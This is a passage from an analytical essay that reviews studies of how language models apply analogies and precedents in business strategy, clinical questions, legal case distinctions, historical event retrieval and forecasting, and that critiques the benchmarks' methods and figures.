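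The students' published success rates are also identical to those in the earlier version, which came from hand grading. If GPT-5 disagreed with the hand grades for 18% of the students, using its grades would probably have changed at least one of the four rates. The article may therefore be comparing students graded by people with models graded by GPT-5.

Some of the published figures don't agree with one another:

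- The introduction says that reasoning models with the hint solved 60% to 80% of the problems, but the results section says 60% to 100%.
- The introduction puts the students' success with the hint at 10% to 30%, but the counts give 8.7% and 37.0%.
- The results section gives Mistral a matching accuracy of 80% to 100%, meaning the share of all its claims and non-claims that were correct, along with zero recall. By the rule applied to the students, a model that never claims the right story can score at most 50%.

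None of these discrepancies reverses the main pattern, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between models.

The comparison with people is also limited, because the students were novices and, unlike the models, worked under time pressure. The article describes them as master's students in one place and undergraduates in another. Executives who had seen many training programmes fail would probably do better on at least one of the problems.

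The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and several were small, cheap versions even then. In a related ranking test by McGovern and colleagues, the later models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually scored the right stories above the wrong ones. Current models are therefore unlikely to apply stories as indiscriminately as GPT-4 did. However, nobody had told those two models that they could use a story to solve a problem, so the test did not encourage over-application in the same way.

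Newer models are not always better at strategy, either. Another paper in the same issue, by Allen and McDonald, tested models in a business simulation. According to a summary by the journal's editor, Todd Zenger (*Strategy Science March 2026 Special Issue*, posted by Technology and Innovation Management, 2026), performance rose strongly until early 2025 and then declined in the leading models, partly because they favoured established businesses over new opportunities.

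### Should models propose and people choose?

Sen and colleagues recommend that models generate many candidate analogies and managers decide which one fits. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), by the editors of the special issue, proposes something similar for actions that a firm has never tried. AI would look for parallels in other industries, and people would judge whether the differences in context matter.

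The arrangement is appealing, but the experiment supports it less than the article suggests. As in the story benchmarks, the models were given the right source, so the experiment did not test retrieval. The article calls it retrieval when a model claimed a story it had just summarised. A model might well produce a long and useful list of business precedents for the drone maker, but the results do not show that the list would include Rolls-Royce.

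The evidence for having people choose the analogies is no stronger. With the hint, the students' precision was 0.67 for one story and 0.75 for the other, while the best reasoning model reached about 0.90 and missed nothing. On those figures, the model would choose better. The students also left the right story unused in 62 of 92 cases, even though they had just read it and knew that a story might help. A manager who filtered a model's suggestions this way would reject most of the good ones.

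A list of analogies suggested by a model may be harder to judge than the two stories were, because a fluent model would supply an argument for each. Sen and colleagues note that they did not study how people use analogies that a model proposes, or whether people defer to them too readily. They suggest showing managers a diagram of the causal links behind each analogy, which seems sensible, but the experiment did not test this either.

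Adding a person can even make a good prediction worse. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models and people to rank 30 technology projects by how much money they would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were still collecting money, so nobody could know the final totals. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

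| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro combined with the best investor | 0.67 |
| Best of three investors with business-school training | 0.45 |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 |

Csaszar and colleagues call the drop from 0.74 to 0.67 an augmentation trap. The drop is a warning about the proposed division of labour but doesn't refute it, because the researchers merged two finished rankings, whereas a manager who read a model's reasons might correct particular mistakes. With only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and the best investor could also be chance (P = 0.063). The pooled managers were also good at spotting the biggest successes. Their top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best-ranking investor's top five.

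Csaszar and colleagues cite the experiment by Sen and colleagues as evidence that models are better than people at matching analogies, while Zenger summarizes it as showing the opposite. The results give some support to both readings. The models solved more of the problems than the students did, and after the hint the best models also chose stories more precisely, but most models chose too many stories.

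More candidate analogies may not lead to better decisions. The editors describe an experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which access to a language model led people to consider more factors, but in less depth, and did not improve their predictions.

Sen and colleagues also suggest dividing the work between people and the model according to which kind of mistake would do more harm. When missing a useful precedent would be worse than following up a false one, as in an urgent crisis, they would rely on the model's high recall. When a false analogy could lead to an irreversible commitment, they would give people the final say. But a crisis can require a decision that is both urgent and irreversible, as in 1956, when Eden had little time to decide on an invasion he could not take back.

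People may contribute more by finding facts than by choosing between analogies. Csaszar and colleagues similarly suggest that where a model already predicts better than people do, people are most useful for framing the question, gathering information and acting on the result. In the training problem, the head of human resources could find out how many employees dropped out of the pilot and how the marketing department did once the course became compulsory. If marketing's productivity also fell, the main problem was probably that the pilot's results left out the employees who quit, and a separate course for each department would not fix that.

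## Medical and legal cases in which the familiar answer is wrong

Business problems are hard to grade. GPT-4's answer about the training course, for example, was arguably half right. Medical and legal problems are clearer because trained experts can often agree on the right answer. Doctors and lawyers also reason from earlier cases, and a single changed fact can reverse the answer. A drug that cures most patients with an infection may kill one who is allergic to it. A former employee who uses a company's secret design may lose in court if he promised to keep it secret, but win if the company released him from the promise. Researchers can therefore write medical and legal versions of the altered puzzles.

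### Clinical questions that defeat habit

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue points to a wrong answer. Psychologists call the habit behind such errors the Einstellung effect, in which people stick with a method that has worked before even when it no longer fits.

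In one question, a patient on blood thinners has become less alert. Doctors would normally suspect bleeding in the brain and order a head scan, which is one of the options. But the patient has anencephaly and, in this question, no brain at all. The intended reasoning is short:

1. Blood thinners and reduced alertness suggest a brain bleed.
2. A brain bleed requires a brain.
3. This patient has none, so a scan has no bleed to find.
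4. The drowsiness has some other cause, or is normal for this patient, so the doctor should get more information before treating it.

GPT-4o got this wrong, arguing that an abnormal recording of the brain's electrical activity made a bleed possible. On another question, OpenAI's o1 suggested rechecking a patient's blood pressure on the forehead, using special cuffs that don't exist. Other questions give a test result just past the usual threshold for treatment, along with a reason the threshold doesn't apply.

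Kim and colleagues wanted to test flexibility rather than knowledge, so they kept only questions that at least two of three physicians thought reasonable for a medical graduate. Five other physicians took the test and averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50% each) and o1 (48%). Several other models scored below 20%.

Those models all date from 2024 or very early 2025, and newer ones have closed the gap with physicians. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), much of the same team, repeated the test in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* and found that Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' scores, while models that don't reason before answering still did poorly. The questions had been on a public website, so some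 of the improvement may come from newer models having seen them in training.

Some of the official answers may also be wrong, since most of the physicians missed 20 of the 100 questions. Kim and colleagues argued that unclear questions would make a model's answers inconsistent, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% of those 20 and consistently wrong on 40%. That argument is fair for unclear questions, but if an official answer is wrong, a good model would consistently be marked wrong. The team also inspected the eight questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and the physicians missed and found no systematic flaw, but a strict examiner could dispute the question about the missing brain, because people with anencephaly usually have some brainstem.

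### Replacing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a simpler change to questions from MedQA, a standard set based on American medical licensing exams. They replaced the correct option, such as "Reassurance" in one question, with "None of the other answers". The patient and the right treatment stay the same, so the change tests whether a model can answer correctly without the familiar words, not whether it notices a new fact.

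A clinician checked 100 altered questions and confirmed that "none" was now the correct answer for 68 of them. Six models answered both the original and altered versions of these 68 questions.

| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The other three (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) lost between 26 and 37 points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were the only reasoning models, and they lost the least. No doctors took the test, so we don't know how many points a person would lose.

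Bedi and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on familiar patterns of answers. But a model could also do worse because the format is strange, it tends to avoid answering "none", or one of the remaining options is defensible.

#### Is the format to blame?

An unusual extra option does not by itself seem to lower models' accuracy. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" as an option to MedQA questions, while keeping the right answer, barely changed three models' scores.

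Removing the right answer is a bigger change, because the solver can no longer recognise it and has to rule out everything else. The options evidently help models a lot. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve current models did much worse on the same medical questions without them. Many medical students would too, so this doesn't prove that the models lack understanding. But when the strongest models were given only the four options, they could reconstruct the hidden question about 25% of the time, which suggests that they had memorised some of the test.

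#### Reluctance to reject every option

Bedi and colleagues did not distinguish between models failing to work out the answer and being reluctant to choose "none". Kim and Jung (2026) tested this distinction with mathematics questions in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly in every earlier run. Then they removed the right option, told the model to abstain if no option was valid, and said that wrong choices would lose points. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19% of the time. Since the models had solved these questions before, they are unlikely to have chosen wrong options because they couldn't work out the answer.

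Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31% of the questions when the prompt included only the penalty, and on 9% when it also included a warning that there might be no valid option. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from assuming that one of the listed answers must be right, as in an ordinary exam.

Models are also less likely to choose "none of the above" when the wrong options are plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested several models built to assign probabilities to a list of choices. When "none of the above" was the only right answer and the other options were random, the models chose it at least 93% of the time. When the wrong options were more plausible, they chose it 79% to 88% of the time on general questions, and only 7% to 37% of the time on material from the European Court of Human Rights.

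#### Has the drop shrunk?

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), two of whom worked on the answer-replacement study, came closest to repeating it in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. They removed the right option from 250 MedQA questions and told the models that they could abstain. GPT-5.4 still picked a wrong option on 64% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 81%. When the prompt required models to abstain unless they were highly confident, these figures fell to 42% and 65%. For most of the models, this instruction lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by only about one percentage point.

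These figures are much worse than the earlier ones, probably more because the two tests differ than because of the models' age. Handler and colleagues did not list "none" as an option, so a model could reject the options only by leaving its answer blank. DeepSeek-R1, which was given both tests, rejected the listed options 84% of the time when "none" was among the choices and 22% of the time when it had to leave the answer blank. The questions and prompts also differed, but a gap that large suggests that the way a model has to reject the options matters a great deal.

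The second difference is that a clinician checked the altered questions in the earlier study. Of the 100 questions, 32 failed the check, presumably because another option was still defensible in many of them. Handler and colleagues describe no such check. Suppose that 32% of their questions also had a defensible option and that the models always chose an answer on those. GPT-5.4 would then have picked a wrong option on 47% of the remaining questions (32 of every 68), and Claude on 72%. Ambiguity could therefore explain part of the failure rate, but not most of it.

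Newer models have caught up with physicians on mARC-QA, but there is no good evidence that replacing the correct answer now lowers accuracy by less than it did before. Reasoning models handled the replacement better than other models in 2025, and later models still often pick an option when every option listed is wrong.

### Changing the patient's symptoms

A closer test of causal reasoning changes the evidence but keeps the format. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the symptoms that distinguish the correct diagnosis from its closest alternative, so that the alternative becomes correct.

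| Model | First case right | Both cases right | Repeated the old diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |

The last column covers only pairs whose first case the model got right. In about half of these pairs, GPT-5 gave the altered patient the original diagnosis. In more than 35% of its errors, it ignored the changed symptoms, as one would expect if it judged cases by overall resemblance.

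The researchers checked for ambiguous cases more thoroughly than the other medical studies did. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and approved 96%. Three models had also vetted every pair, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two agreed with the new diagnosis. Two of the three were GPT-5 and Gemini, so at least one of them accepted the suggested diagnosis in every pair the researchers kept. Accepting a diagnosis is easier than finding it, but their agreement suggests that the models often had the knowledge they needed.

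Still, GPT-5 would probably miss decisive evidence in fewer than half of ordinary patients, because Chen, Zhu and colleagues chose cases in which the two leading diseases were almost equally likely. No doctors took the test for comparison. GPT-5's baseline accuracy was 54%, so some of its correct first diagnoses may have been lucky.

Models of about the same generation could match physicians on mARC-QA but did very badly here, possibly because the decisive fact in mARC-QA is often bizarre, such as a missing brain, while in these cases it is one symptom among many. A briefing on a territorial dispute is more like these cases, since it might mention the ruler's limited aims only once in several pages that make the dispute sound like 1938.

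### How lawyers distinguish a precedent

Courts in common-law countries generally follow earlier rulings in similar cases. A lawyer who dislikes a precedent will try to distinguish it, which means showing that the two cases differ in a way that justifies a different result.

Researchers in AI and law have long represented such comparisons with factors, which are typical facts that favour one side or the other. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) describes the best-known list, a set of 26 factors for trade secret disputes that legal experts compiled for a program called CATO. For example, a company suing over a trade secret has a stronger case if it took security measures and a weaker one if its competitors already knew the secret.

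*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that a new case should have the same outcome as a precedent if it has every factor that supported the earlier winner and no additional factor against that side. If either condition fails, a lawyer arguing against the precedent can point to a relevant difference between the cases.

In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) give an example of a company suing a former employee. In the precedent, the employee won.

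| Fact | Favours | Precedent | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company had no security measures | Employee | Yes | Yes |
| The company waived confidentiality | Employee | No | Yes |
| The employee knew the information was confidential | Company | No | Yes |

The waiver is a difference between the cases, but it makes the employee's position even stronger, so it doesn't help the company distinguish the precedent. The employee's knowledge does help, because it shows that the employee had notice of confidentiality, which nothing in the earlier case showed. The company's lawyer can therefore argue that the precedent should not decide the new case.

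The other side can downplay a distinction if another fact supports the same conclusion. Suppose a company won a trade secret case partly because its employee had signed a confidentiality agreement. A later company has no such agreement but has good security, including locked filing cabinets. Its lawyer can reply that both companies took reasonable steps to protect their secrets. The agreement and the cabinets have little in common on the surface, but they play the same role in the argument, which makes the cases structurally similar.

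### Listing differences and judging which ones matter

Zhang and colleagues call a distinction significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and the opponent can't downplay it. They gave models three tasks of rising difficulty: list every distinction between two cases, analyse whether a given distinction is significant, and list all the significant ones. A program generated 253 pairs of cases for each task, with four factors per case, and worked out the answers from fixed rules. The prompts explained the rules and, for the harder tasks, included a diagram showing which facts support which legal concerns.

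| Model | List distinctions | Analyse one | List all significant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

In the last task, a single mistake makes the whole list wrong. If a pair of cases has four distinctions and a model judges each correctly 92% of the time, it should get about 72% of the lists right (0.92⁴). GPT-5 got 23%, so accumulated mistakes probably don't fully explain its score. For the reasoning version of Qwen, the same calculation predicts 38%, which is close to its actual score. The comparison is rough, since the tasks used different cases.

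One of gpt-oss-120b's mistakes was to list the identical products in the new case as a significant distinction from the precedent. The identical products favoured the company suing, but in the precedent the defendant had used invasive techniques to get the information. The model had compared the facts correctly but missed that both supported the same legal issue.

Models in the study often wrote more before wrong answers than before right ones. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens of reasoning before wrong answers and 3,081 before right ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect unfocused overthinking, but harder cases could also explain the pattern, since they would produce both more writing and more errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro also showed the opposite tendency, writing slightly more before right answers.

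The unfamiliar format is a serious rival explanation, because lawyers don't normally read cases as lists of codes, and the study has no scores from lawyers. Ambiguity is less of a concern, since the rules fix every answer, though a real court might disagree with the rules. The models are from 2025, and there appears to be no published repeat of these tasks with newer ones. Still, the first and last columns show that the models could list the differences perfectly but had trouble working out which ones mattered. Having adviser models list likenesses and differences, as May and Neustadt recommended to governments, may therefore not be enough to make them careful.

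### Real precedents and old statutes

Models do better in some tests that are closer to legal practice. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o's rulings were strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy, while professional judges showed the opposite pattern. If sympathy for the defendant counts as a surface feature, GPT-4o was less easily misled by it than the judges were.

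Lawfare used a newer model to replay the appeal over the American law against TikTok. When asked to distinguish a precedent about the right to receive foreign speech, the model immediately gave arguments that the government's lawyer had reached only after a judge pressed him. The model may have seen those arguments in training, because the hearing was public. It also did badly when a question included a fictitious ruling.

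Amended statutes test more directly whether models apply the familiar law out of habit. The earlier version of a law often still governs events from before the amendment, so the date of the events can decide the case. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), all nine main models scored above 70% on cases under the new law and below 25% on cases under the old one. The gap persisted in the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol got 41% of the old-law cases right at its lowest effort setting and 33% at its highest.

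## Searching history for parallels to current events

A minister usually has only a current event, such as a blockade or a run on a currency, and wants to know which past event would help them understand it. An adviser model then has to find a past event before it can judge the comparison, whereas a lawyer distinguishing a precedent already has the precedent.

A search through all of history can't compare the causes of every case, so it usually starts with cases that have similar descriptions. This first step may exclude far analogies. Puranam and colleagues add that people often settle for the first satisfactory analogy without considering the alternatives.

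Errors in finding and choosing precedents also compound. Suppose a search finds the best precedent 40% of the time, and the model picks it in 90% of those cases. The minister then gets the best precedent 36% of the time, and perfect judgement in choosing would raise that only to 40%.

A missing precedent is also harder to notice than a bad one. Eisenhower could object to Eden's comparison with the 1930s, but a letter about Hitler would not have reminded him of the Mexican oil dispute.

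### Six ways to find a parallel

*Past Meets Present* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), presented at the ACL conference in 2025, gave language models the name and description of an event and asked for one analogous event from the past. Twenty of the test events had a well-known analogy that served as the right answer, such as the 1918 influenza for COVID-19. The other 160 had no accepted analogy. Of these, 50 came from war, 50 from politics, 50 from culture and society, and only 10 from economics, so the study is of little use to investors.

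The researchers compared two methods that search a fixed collection of 658 events with four that rely on the model's memory:

- **Direct retrieval** turns every description into an embedding and takes the event whose embedding is closest.
- **Two-stage retrieval** shortlists the ten closest events and has the model choose one.
- **Direct generation** asks the model to name an event.
- **Two-stage generation** asks for ten events, checks on Wikipedia that they happened, and has the model choose one after reading their descriptions.
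- **Generation with summaries** does the same, but first condenses each event into its topic, background, process and result.
- **Self-reflection** asks for five events at a time. A second prompt has the model either choose one or explain what is wrong with the list, in which case it proposes five more.

### Scoring an analogy

With no right answers for most events, Li and colleagues had to find another way to grade the results. They had GPT-4 write one sentence about each of the four parts of an event, then rate how similar the two events were on each part, from 1 to 4. The instructions told it to consider abstract similarity and ignore shared wording. A program separately measured word overlap, which is the number of different words the two sentences share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out common words such as "the". The score is a sum over the four parts:

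score = Σ weight × abstract similarity × max(0.35 − word overlap, 0)

The weights are 0.5 for topic, 1 for background, 2 for process and 2 for result. Subtracting the overlap lowers the score when two descriptions use the same words, and a part with an overlap of 0.35 or more contributes nothing.

For COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza, the paper's background sentences are "COVID-19 pandemic began in 2019 with a novel coronavirus" and "Spanish pandemic emerged in 1918 with an H1N1 influenza virus". Without common words such as "in" and "with", the two sentences contain 12 different words and share only "pandemic", so the overlap is 1/12, or 0.083. Suppose GPT-4 rates every part 3 and the other overlaps are close to the study's averages.

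| Part | Weight | Abstract similarity | Word overlap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.5 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.5 × 3 × 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Background | 1 | 3 | 0.083 | 1 × 3 × 0.267 = 0.80 |
| Process | 2 | 3 | 0.10 | 2 × 3 × 0.25 = 1.50 |
| Result | 2 | 3 | 0.10 | 2 × 3 × 0.25 = 1.50 |

The total is 4.10. The highest possible score is 7.7, for a pair that GPT-4 rates 4 on every part and that shares no words.

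### What the methods achieved

The table gives the average scores for GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3.1 8B. Direct retrieval doesn't use either model, so its scores are the same for both.

| Method | GPT-3.5, well-known | GPT-3.5, other events | Llama, well-known | Llama, other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct retrieval | 3.67 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 3.64 |
| Two-stage retrieval | 3.41 | 3.21 | 3.38 | 3.60 |
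| Direct generation | 3.97 | 3.69 | 3.90 | 3.73 |
| Two-stage generation | 3.74 | 3.65 | 3.81 | 3.77 |
| Generation with summaries | 4.14 | 3.83 | 3.92 | 3.90 |
| Self-reflection | 4.18 | 3.93 | 4.13 | 3.91 |

Self-reflection scored highest throughout. Compared with direct generation, which simply asks GPT-3.5 for an event, it raised the average score from 3.97 to 4.18 on the well-known analogies and from 3.69 to 3.93 on the others. Three history undergraduates ranked GPT-3.5's answers from the four generation methods and also preferred self-reflection. They liked direct generation on the well-known analogies but not on the others, as one would expect if the famous comparisons were in GPT-3.5's training data.

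Reflection probably contributed little. It led to a new list only about 10% of the time, and no more often when the model had just one candidate to consider. On the less familiar events, most of the gain came from the summaries (3.69 to 3.83), and the remaining difference is small enough to be chance. Making the model reflect twice before answering raised the score to 4.03, but five rounds lowered it to 3.85. The model rarely rejected a lone candidate, much as models in a medical exam pick a wrong option when every option is wrong. Most of the candidates may have been good enough, but a model that accepts nine out of ten of its first candidates provides little protection against a plausible distractor.

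Li and colleagues also conclude that generating events works better than retrieving them, by 0.25 points on average, but this result depends on the penalty for shared words. On the less familiar events, GPT-4 gave the directly retrieved events higher similarity ratings on all four parts than the events GPT-3.5 named from memory (averages of 2.97 to 3.29, compared with 2.63 to 2.88). Direct generation scored slightly higher overall only because its events shared less wording with the target.

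Some penalty for shared wording is reasonable because Li and colleagues noticed that models tended to propose events involving the same countries or people. They call this stereotyping, and it amounts to retrieval by surface similarity. But shared wording is only a rough sign of it. If two crises both involve nuclear weapons, the shared word "nuclear" marks an important similarity. The penalty can also outweigh a real improvement in the analogy. A part rated 4 with an overlap of 0.17 scores 0.72 before weighting, while a part rated 3 with an overlap of 0.10 scores 0.75.

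### Results and causes

To choose the weights and the 0.35 threshold, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 propose four analogies for each well-known event and asked three annotators to rank them. They kept the settings that agreed best with the annotators, which gave a rank correlation of 0.73. With four items, swapping one neighbouring pair gives a correlation of 0.8 and swapping two separate pairs gives 0.6, so the score's ranking was typically close to the annotators' but not identical. Agreement would probably be lower on new events, because the researchers measured it on the same rankings they had used to choose the settings.

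The bigger problem for an adviser is that the score weights the result so heavily. An encyclopedia records the results of past events, but a minister in the middle of a crisis asks for advice because the result is still unknown.

Suez shows how much this can matter. Egypt kept the canal and compensated the company's shareholders, so with hindsight the result is much more like Mexico's than Germany's. But in August 1956, an adviser using the score would have had to guess the result, which the analogy was supposed to help predict. An adviser who shared Eden's fears would have written "further seizures", making Munich look like the better match. If this changed the similarity of the results from 1 to 4, at an overlap of 0.10, Munich's score would rise by 1.5 points, about six times the gain from self-reflection.

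One could leave out each event's outcome, or describe the event only up to a date before the outcome, as *WorldReasoner* (2026) does for forecasting questions. A model may still remember the outcome from its training data, a problem that Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hindcast*.

The score also doesn't measure whether the background produced the result in the same way in both events, since GPT-4 compares backgrounds and results separately. In the paper's summary, for example, both pandemics spread from person to person, killed many people and harmed the economy, which would earn high ratings for process and result. But the 1918 influenza killed unusually many young adults, while COVID-19 was most dangerous to the old. The score wouldn't reflect this difference, and a health minister who relied on the parallel to decide whom to protect first would have made a serious mistake.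 Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess the models' reasons for choosing an event.

*Past Meets Present* shows that even older models could name past events that look broadly similar to a current one. The study doesn't address whether knowing about those events would have improved anyone's decision.

#### Two descriptions of one event

For some controversial events, Li and colleagues also wrote two different descriptions and gave both to GPT-3.5. One description of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 presented the crowd as people who felt ignored and wanted to defend the Constitution, and GPT-3.5 compared the event to the storming of the Bastille. The other called the attack an attempt to overturn a legitimate election, and GPT-3.5 compared it to the Reichstag fire of 1933. But GPT-3.5 compared Edward Snowden's leaks to the Pentagon Papers whether the description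 presented him as a defender of privacy or as a traitor.

Changing the analogy was defensible, since the two accounts of the Capitol attack attributed different aims to the crowd, and aims are part of the causal structure. But the Reichstag fire is a strange choice. Hitler's government was already in office and used the fire as a pretext for suspending civil liberties, and nothing in the second description corresponds to that. The most obvious similarity is that both events took place in a parliament building.

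These are a few hand-picked examples from an old model, so they don't show how often wording changes the analogy. But they suggest an easy precaution, which is to have two people who disagree about a crisis each describe it to the model. If it gives them different precedents, those precedents mostly reflect what each person already believed, and the useful next step is to find out which description is true.

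### Newer agents and stricter matching

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B worked from memory or a small collection. Current agents can search the web and read for as long as the task requires, but this doesn't seem to have solved the problem. *Analogical Deep Research* (July 2026), by Yongqiang Chen and colleagues, presents a benchmark for finding and using historical analogies in forecasts. According to its abstract, as reproduced by lonepatient.top (2026), agents do poorly because they match events on surface features and neglect the underlying mechanisms. The paper's remedy, CANA, has the agent break events down into their structure, look for the same mechanism in both the past and current events, and check several analogies against one another. This improved the analogies by "up to 10%", but that is a best case, and the team describes the project as ongoing.

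A search can also require more than a high similarity rating to accept a match. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026), which looks for ideas that could transfer between scientific fields, accepts two papers as analogous only if the supplied texts support at least two correspondences between their parts and one shared relation. The judge cannot use outside knowledge to fill gaps. Citations used only as background or motivation don't count, nor does earlier work on the same problem.

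This rule would exclude some of the vaguest historical comparisons, because someone would have to write down what corresponds to what. It would not have excluded Eden's comparison, which has two correspondences (Nasser with Hitler, the canal with the Rhineland) and one shared relation, the seizure. For political advice, the rule would also need to require that the shared relation be the one the recommendation depends on.

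Excluding earlier work on the same problem makes sense for scientists who want ideas from elsewhere, but a government should probably include it, since near analogies are often useful too.

### One parallel or many

An adviser can also search history for a group of similar cases and count how often each outcome followed. Forecasters call the group a comparison class and the frequency a base rate. For Suez, an adviser might list governments that had nationalised a foreign company and count how many went on to seize something else. A single vivid case then has much less influence on the answer.

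Some evidence from human forecasters favours searching history for parallels. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier study, also led by Karvetski, in which comparison-class reasoning was among the features of written explanations that correlated best with a forecaster's accuracy. The 2026 study used GPT-4o to score 55,463 explanations from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015, for 60 patterns of reasoning. It scored the use of analogies separately from statistical reasoning, which includes comparison classes.

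The researchers combined the 60 scores into one, which had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season. The combined score was better at identifying people likely to do badly than at identifying the very best. These correlations show that the reasoning in an explanation contains some information about the quality of the judgement, but the score combines too many patterns to attribute them to analogies or comparison classes in particular. Better forecasters may also have known more and written differently as a result.

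Human ratings of an explanation's quality were less closely related to forecast accuracy than the combined score was, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.23 on the same subset of single forecasts. The raters strongly favoured long explanations (a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count), although length had almost no relation to accuracy. This is awkward for anyone who relies on adviser models, which can easily produce a long and learned list of parallels.

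Using a comparison class still requires understanding causes, because somebody has to decide which cases belong in it. For Suez, a class of governments that nationalised a foreign company includes Mexico, while a class of authoritarian rulers who defied Britain and France includes Germany.

A reference class of past events can also become outdated. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus gave a 25% chance that New York's 2025 mayoral election would reach 1.3 million ballots, because no mayoral election there had reached that number since 2001. But those earlier races were uncompetitive, unlike the one in 2025.

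In the other case, Opus had to say whether the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its official value between 15 October and the end of 2025. The peso had already fallen 6.5% in five days, and Opus extrapolated from that fall to a probability of 85%. Opus noted in its written reasons that a midterm election was six days away and that the governing side was leading, which would normally strengthen a currency. It had found the fact that made the recent fall a poor guide, but it still gave the fall more weight. The election went as expected, the peso rose by about 10% the next day, and its loss by the end of the year was only about 5%. FutureSearch chose these two cases to illustrate mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how often Opus makes them.

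## Crisis and investment advice when names and dates are changed

American officials already have language models on their office computers. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, mentions StateChat at the State Department, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT at the Defense Department, and ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI offers to government agencies. These tools mostly summarise data and draft text, but the Defense Department also wants AI to support decisions and plan for possible scenarios, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) note in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. In finance, at least one in ten retail investors used a chatbot to pick stocks, Reuters reported in September 2025.

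People who ask for such advice normally name the countries or companies involved. If only the name changes, should the advice change? That depends on why the name matters, and there are three main possibilities:

- The model may treat the name as a surface feature, for example by reading any dispute that involves Germany as another 1938.
- The model may remember what happened next. If someone asks a current model to advise on Lehman Brothers as of early 2008, the model has already read that the bank failed that September.
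- The name may carry real information, as "Russia" does about nuclear weapons.

When nobody knows yet how a decision will turn out, advice about it should change only in response to real information. Two checks help to distinguish this from other causes of a change in advice.

| Cause of the name's effect | If the briefing states the facts the name implies | If the event came after the model's training |
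|---|---|---|
| Surface matching | The name still matters | The name still matters |
| Memory of the outcome | The name still matters | The name stops mattering |
| Real information | The name mostly stops mattering | The name still matters |

Dates can have the same three effects. A model given the date "September 2008" can infer something about interest rates and banking rules, but also how the crisis ended. The checks are imperfect because nobody can list everything that "Russia" implies. So if a small effect remains after the briefing states the main facts, it is weak evidence of surface matching.

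### Which countries models tell to use force

CSIS and the data company Scale AI ran the largest study of how country names affect crisis advice. Jensen and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 on 400 scenarios written by international relations specialists. The scenarios had placeholders for the countries, and filling them with different pairs produced 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void because it considers the terms unequal. Its neighbour regards the matter as settled, and the disputed area holds important natural resources. The model must advise the first country either to accept the treaty or to occupy the area and negotiate from there.

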